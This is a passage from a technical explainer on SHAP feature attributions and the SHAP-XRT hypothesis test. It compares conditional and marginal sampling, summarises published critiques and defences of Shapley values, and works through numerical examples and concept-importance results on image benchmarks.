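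Unlike p-values, wealths can also be averaged without losing their guarantee. Under the global null hypothesis, neither game has a positive expected profit, so the average of the two wealths has the same guarantee as each one. With the second sign fixed at 1, every round is a tie and the wealth stays at 1. The average therefore reaches 20 when the first game's wealth reaches 39, which takes 12 wins instead of 10. One could thus keep the Shapley weights and still reject the global null hypothesis, although Teneggi and Sulam do not combine their tests this way.

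When they test many concepts, they control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are wrong. With 20 concepts at the 5 percent level, the first to be rejected must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200, the third 133, and so on. They also rank concepts by how quickly the tests reject, since p-values don't measure the size of an effect. Rejection time doesn't quite measure size either. For single images, they scale the scoring function to the typical distance between outputs, so a small but consistent change can lead to a quick rejection.

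### Results with animals, birds and photographs

One check used a network that counts coloured digits in artificial images. In the training data, the number of green fives affects the number of red threes only if the image contains orange threes. The test for single images almost always found the green fives important when orange threes were present, and kept false alarms within the limit when orange threes were absent. Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights influential pixels, marked only the red threes.

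*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024), a longer version of the paper, gives the details of three experiments with eight vision-language models. The experiments used 37,322 animal photographs (AwA2), 11,788 bird photographs (CUB) and 13,394 photographs of ten everyday classes (Imagenette). For comparison, they also used a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which replaces the classifier with a simpler one that works directly on the concepts. Rank agreement measures how similarly the eight models rank the concepts and is 1 for identical rankings. The F1 score compares the concepts found important with human annotations and is 1 for a perfect match.

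| Photographs | Method | Rank agreement | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Concept alone | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Animals | Concept given the others | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Animals | Bottleneck model | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Everyday classes | Concept alone | 0.51 | – |
| Everyday classes | Concept given the others | 0.54 | – |
| Everyday classes | Single images | 0.59 | – |
| Everyday classes | Bottleneck model | 0.45 | – |
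| Birds | Single images | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The bottleneck model was also less accurate on the everyday classes, at 95.9 percent compared with 99.0 percent for the original classifiers. On the animals, the gap between 0.57 and 0.53 is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.14.

The task was easier in the bird experiment, where the result looks strongest. The test received the human annotations instead of estimating which concepts an image contained. Of the 14 concepts per image, seven were present and especially typical of the species, and seven were absent. The F1 score of 0.93 therefore shows that the test separates typical features from absent ones. Annotations of the birds can't show whether the classifiers rely on these features.

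Teneggi and Sulam could not test every possible set of concepts, so they ran 100 tests per concept with random sets of a fixed size. They called a concept important if more than 5 percent of its tests rejected. This rule does not keep false alarms at 5 percent, although they describe it as statistically valid. If each test had exactly a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, more than five of 100 independent tests would reject about 38 percent of the time. The betting tests may well raise false alarms less than 5 percent of the time, which would make the problem smaller.

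Later work also suggests that more powerful tests are possible. *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting* uses antisymmetric payoffs, which change sign when the two draws are swapped. According to *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026), bets of this kind are valid but may discard substantial information. The paper also describes an alternative that makes wealth grow as fast as possible on average if a particular model of the outcome is correct.

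## What does SHAP measure, and which criticisms does the test answer?

A SHAP value depends on how the software fills in the features outside the coalition. Conditional sampling draws them from their distribution given the features in the coalition, so an old, heavy patient gets a blood pressure typical of old, heavy people. Marginal sampling draws them from the whole population, whatever the values in the coalition. Both methods give the same SHAP values if the features are independent, as in the example with two warning signs. If the features are correlated, one method can give a feature a value of zero when the other does not.

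Suppose a model takes two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value of feature 1, ignoring feature 2. Feature 1 equals 1 half the time overall, but 90 percent of the time when feature 2 is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Features held at their observed values | Average output, conditional sampling | Average output, marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.5 |
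| Both | 1 | 1 |

Conditional sampling gives

φ(1) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.3 and φ(2) = ½ (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.2,

while marginal sampling gives 0.5 and 0. Both pairs sum to 0.5, the prediction minus the base value, but conditional sampling assigns two fifths of that to a feature the model never uses.

The SHAP-XRT paper defines the test with conditional sampling. When no other feature is fixed, fixing feature 2 at 1 raises the share of outputs equal to 1 from 50 to 90 percent. The null hypothesis is therefore false, and with L = 20 and K = 99 the expected p-value is about 0.012. The test is right to reject, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the model uses feature 2. Under marginal sampling, fixing feature 2 changes nothing, and the null hypothesis is true for both coalitions. Teneggi and colleagues set aside the dispute over conditional and marginal sampling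 in a footnote.

### The model or the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal averages, which are easier to compute, as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal averages are the right definition. They distinguish a person's real features from a program's inputs. Age and blood pressure are correlated in people, but whoever runs the program can change one input and leave the other alone. Measuring the effect of an input therefore means setting it and drawing the rest from their usual joint distribution. In causal inference this is an intervention, and the average output after it is the marginal average. The argument requires no knowledge of how the features influence each other in the world.

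Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of the case above in which the two features are always equal. Conditional sampling then gives the unused feature 0.25, half of the credit. This is consistent with the nullity axiom, which gives zero to a player that adds nothing to the game. In the game that conditional sampling defines, the unused feature does add something, because its value reveals the other feature's value. Satisfying the axiom in that game therefore doesn't guarantee a zero for features the model ignores.

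Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional sampling depends on the application. They compare credit risk modelling with biological discovery and find that a different choice works better in each. Someone auditing a lender's model wants to know which inputs the model uses, and this favours marginal sampling. A biologist may care about any gene that carries information about a disease, even if the model uses a correlated gene instead, and this favours conditional sampling.

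One of their examples reappears in *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, a 2025 tutorial by Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal at the computer vision conference CVPR. A linear model predicts mortality from health-survey data and gives body mass index a weight of zero. Under marginal sampling, each SHAP value in a linear model is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, so body mass index scores zero for everyone. Under conditional sampling, it can get a nonzero score because it is correlated with waist circumference, which the model also includes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option that accounts for known causal relationships between the features.

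The way SHAP-XRT samples missing features affects which question the test answers, but it doesn't change the bound in Theorem 2. The proof assumes that outputs lie between 0 and 1 and that draws are independent, but it doesn't depend on where the missing features come from. The bound therefore also holds for marginal sampling, and even for the fixed average image in the blood-smear experiment.

By contrast, the limits on the one-draw test rely on conditional sampling. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two ID numbers in a record match. In real records they always match, and they are spread evenly over 100 values. With the first number fixed, marginal sampling draws a matching second number only 1 percent of the time. Also fixing the second number raises the average output from 0.01 to 1, so γ is 0.99 and the one-draw test rejects for almost every input, far more than the 5 percent maximum under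 conditional sampling. Conditional sampling would always draw the matching number, so fixing it would not change the average output. The rejections under marginal sampling come from the model's output on mismatched records, which never occur in the data.

### Correlated features and real outcomes

In *Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO*, Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman examine what Shapley values mean when features are correlated. LOCO measures a feature's importance by leaving it out. Teneggi and colleagues credit Verdinelli and Wasserman with raising the problem that a large or small Shapley value has no clear statistical meaning when features are correlated. The unused feature's value of 0.2 is an example, since all of it comes from correlation.

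David Watson and colleagues (2023) redefine the game in terms of uncertainty about the true outcome. As Chattopadhyay and colleagues present it, the value of a coalition is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcome's distribution given all the features and its distribution given only the coalition. This divergence measures the information about the outcome that the coalition leaves out. If the outcome is independent of a feature given the coalition's observed values, the feature's marginal contribution is zero.

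In the example above, suppose the true outcome always equals feature 1. For the input (1, 1), the features together supply one bit of information, of which feature 1 gets 0.58 and feature 2 gets 0.42. Giving feature 2 credit is reasonable because it helps predict the outcome when feature 1 is unknown. SHAP-XRT, by contrast, doesn't assume that the model's predictions match the true probabilities.

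### Dropping features with small scores

Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a data set and drop the features with the smallest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that under marginal sampling this can drop a feature the model depends on. In their main example, all the data lie on a ring in the plane. The SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point of the ring, yet the model's output there depends on feature 1. Marginal sampling combines coordinates from different points, and many of the combinations fall off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a linear program to choose the model's outputs for those combinations so that the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero everywhere on the ring.

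Their remedy is to compute SHAP values for all combinations of the features' values, including those that never occur together. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at every such combination, the model doesn't depend on that feature there, and it can be dropped. If the feature's average SHAP value over these combinations is small, dropping it can change the predictions only by a limited amount. In practice, one shuffles each column of the data table separately before computing the SHAP values. The guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation method, even if its estimates of the true SHAP values are poor.

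SHAP-XRT suggests another solution, because it tests each coalition separately. Suppose two real inputs differ only in feature 1 and have different outputs. Redrawing feature 1 while holding the other features fixed gives the same average output for both inputs, because they share the fixed values. Their actual outputs differ, so at least one is not equal to that average, and the null hypothesis is false for that input. So if the null hypothesis were true for every coalition at every real input, one could drop the feature without looking at impossible combinations.

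This is harder to use than it sounds, because failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't prove it true, and a feature may matter only for inputs that nobody tested. The result also depends on how the p-values are combined. With two features, a SHAP value of zero means that the two marginal contributions are both zero or cancel exactly. If they cancel, large batches give one p-value near 0 and one near 1, a pattern that the Bonferroni correction can detect but Lemma 1 can't. To learn how much harm dropping a feature would do, a user still needs the theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

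### A decisive feature with a score of zero

A more basic objection is that even exact SHAP scores can mislead. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a model with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1 − 6α when the second is 0 and 1 + 2α when the second is 1, where α is any nonzero number. With α = ¼, those two outputs are −0.5 and 1.5.

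For the input (1, 1), the average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with the first feature fixed, 1.25 with the second fixed and 1 with both. The scores are

φ(1) = ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0 and φ(2) = ½ (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25.

The first feature guarantees the output of 1 by itself but gets a score of zero. The second gets all the credit, although it can't change the output while the first is 1. In general the second feature's score is α, so one can make it as large as one likes. Switching between conditional and marginal sampling doesn't change these scores, because the two agree for independent features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) also gives a continuous model with the same pattern of scores, to answer the objection that such models are artificial.

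These critics call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose observed values guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a talk given in July, reports how often SHAP conflicts with this standard across all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. In 12 percent, a relevant feature scores zero for at least one input. The worst error, ranking an irrelevant feature first, is much rarer. It occurs in 1,664 of about a million combinations of function and input, or 0.16 percent. The count gives every possible function equal weight, although most of them look nothing like a trained model.

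The critics keep Shapley's rule but change the game it is applied to, so that a coalition is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, the first feature then scores 1 and the second scores 0. Their program, nuSHAP, estimates these corrected scores.

The corrected game also has drawbacks. A coalition that preserves the prediction in 99.9 percent of cases gets no more value than one that never does. For complex models, nuSHAP can't check every possible input, so it checks a sample. With many features, few sampled records will match the input on even a few of them, and a small coalition may pass only because the sample contains no counterexample.

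Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that gives more weight to the top features and equals 1 for a perfect match. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. They conclude there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris data. Low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two programs measure different things.

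### Running SHAP-XRT on the counterexample

To apply SHAP-XRT to the counterexample, we can rescale the outputs so that −0.5 becomes 0, 1 becomes 0.75 and 1.5 becomes 1. The table uses the mean of 100 outputs and K = 99.

| Feature tested | Already fixed | γ | Expected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| First | Second | −0.125 | 1 |
| Second | Nothing | 0.25 | 0.01 |
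| Second | First | 0 | 1 |

With the Bonferroni correction, both features have a p-value of about 0.02, so the test detects the decisive feature, which SHAP scores at zero. Lemma 1 would miss it, as it did when both warning signs were present. But the test also detects the second feature, which the critics consider irrelevant, and the p-values don't rank either feature above the other.

Beyond this example too, every relevant feature has a false global null hypothesis, provided that the sampling can produce every combination of values. A relevant feature belongs to a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. With the rest of that set fixed, fixing the feature as well makes the output constant, while leaving it random lets the output vary, so the two distributions differ. But an irrelevant feature can also have a false global null hypothesis, as the second feature shows. SHAP-XRT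 can therefore answer the complaint that SHAP overlooks relevant features, but not the complaint that it gives credit to irrelevant ones.

The seriousness of the second complaint depends on what it means for a feature to matter. In the example with two warning signs and the input (1, 0), the first sign guarantees the alert, so the second is irrelevant by the critics' standard. The second sign's SHAP value of −0.045 still reflects something true about the model, though it doesn't explain why the alert went off.

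A user who cares only about which features guarantee the prediction can test a different function, which equals 1 if the model's output matches the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the counterexample, fixing the first feature raises this function's average from 0.5 to 1 whether or not the second is fixed, and the second has no effect. Even Lemma 1 would detect the first feature. Marques-Silva describes SHAP scores based on this function as an initial compromise. These scores remove the known problems for models with more than two possible outputs, but not for yes-or-no models, where the new function is the model itself or its reverse.

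### In defence of SHAP

Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik (2025), who acknowledge its limitations but point to its wide use and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. He and Shaposhnik defend SHAP's usefulness but do not address the counterexample.

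A more direct reply is that SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average, not what guarantees it. Janzing and colleagues had already defended this reading against a different objection. They argue that in a model that adds two features, the feature whose value is further from its average should get more credit, and a feature at its average should get none, even though changing it would change the output. On this reading, a feature that scores zero can still affect the output, so the score can mislead someone who wants to know what would change a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant.

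Jeremias Sulam, one of the creators of SHAP-XRT, takes a middle position in his part of the CVPR tutorial. He concludes that the choice of sampling distribution requires care and depends on the setting, and that Shapley values "can be used to test for specific statistical claims", although Shapley proposed them for another purpose. He also asks whether researchers should focus on conditional independence tests alone. The tutorial then presents the tests of named concepts that he and Teneggi built on betting. In its example, such a test can directly address whether the piano in a picture matters for the prediction "cat", given that the picture also shows a cute mammal.
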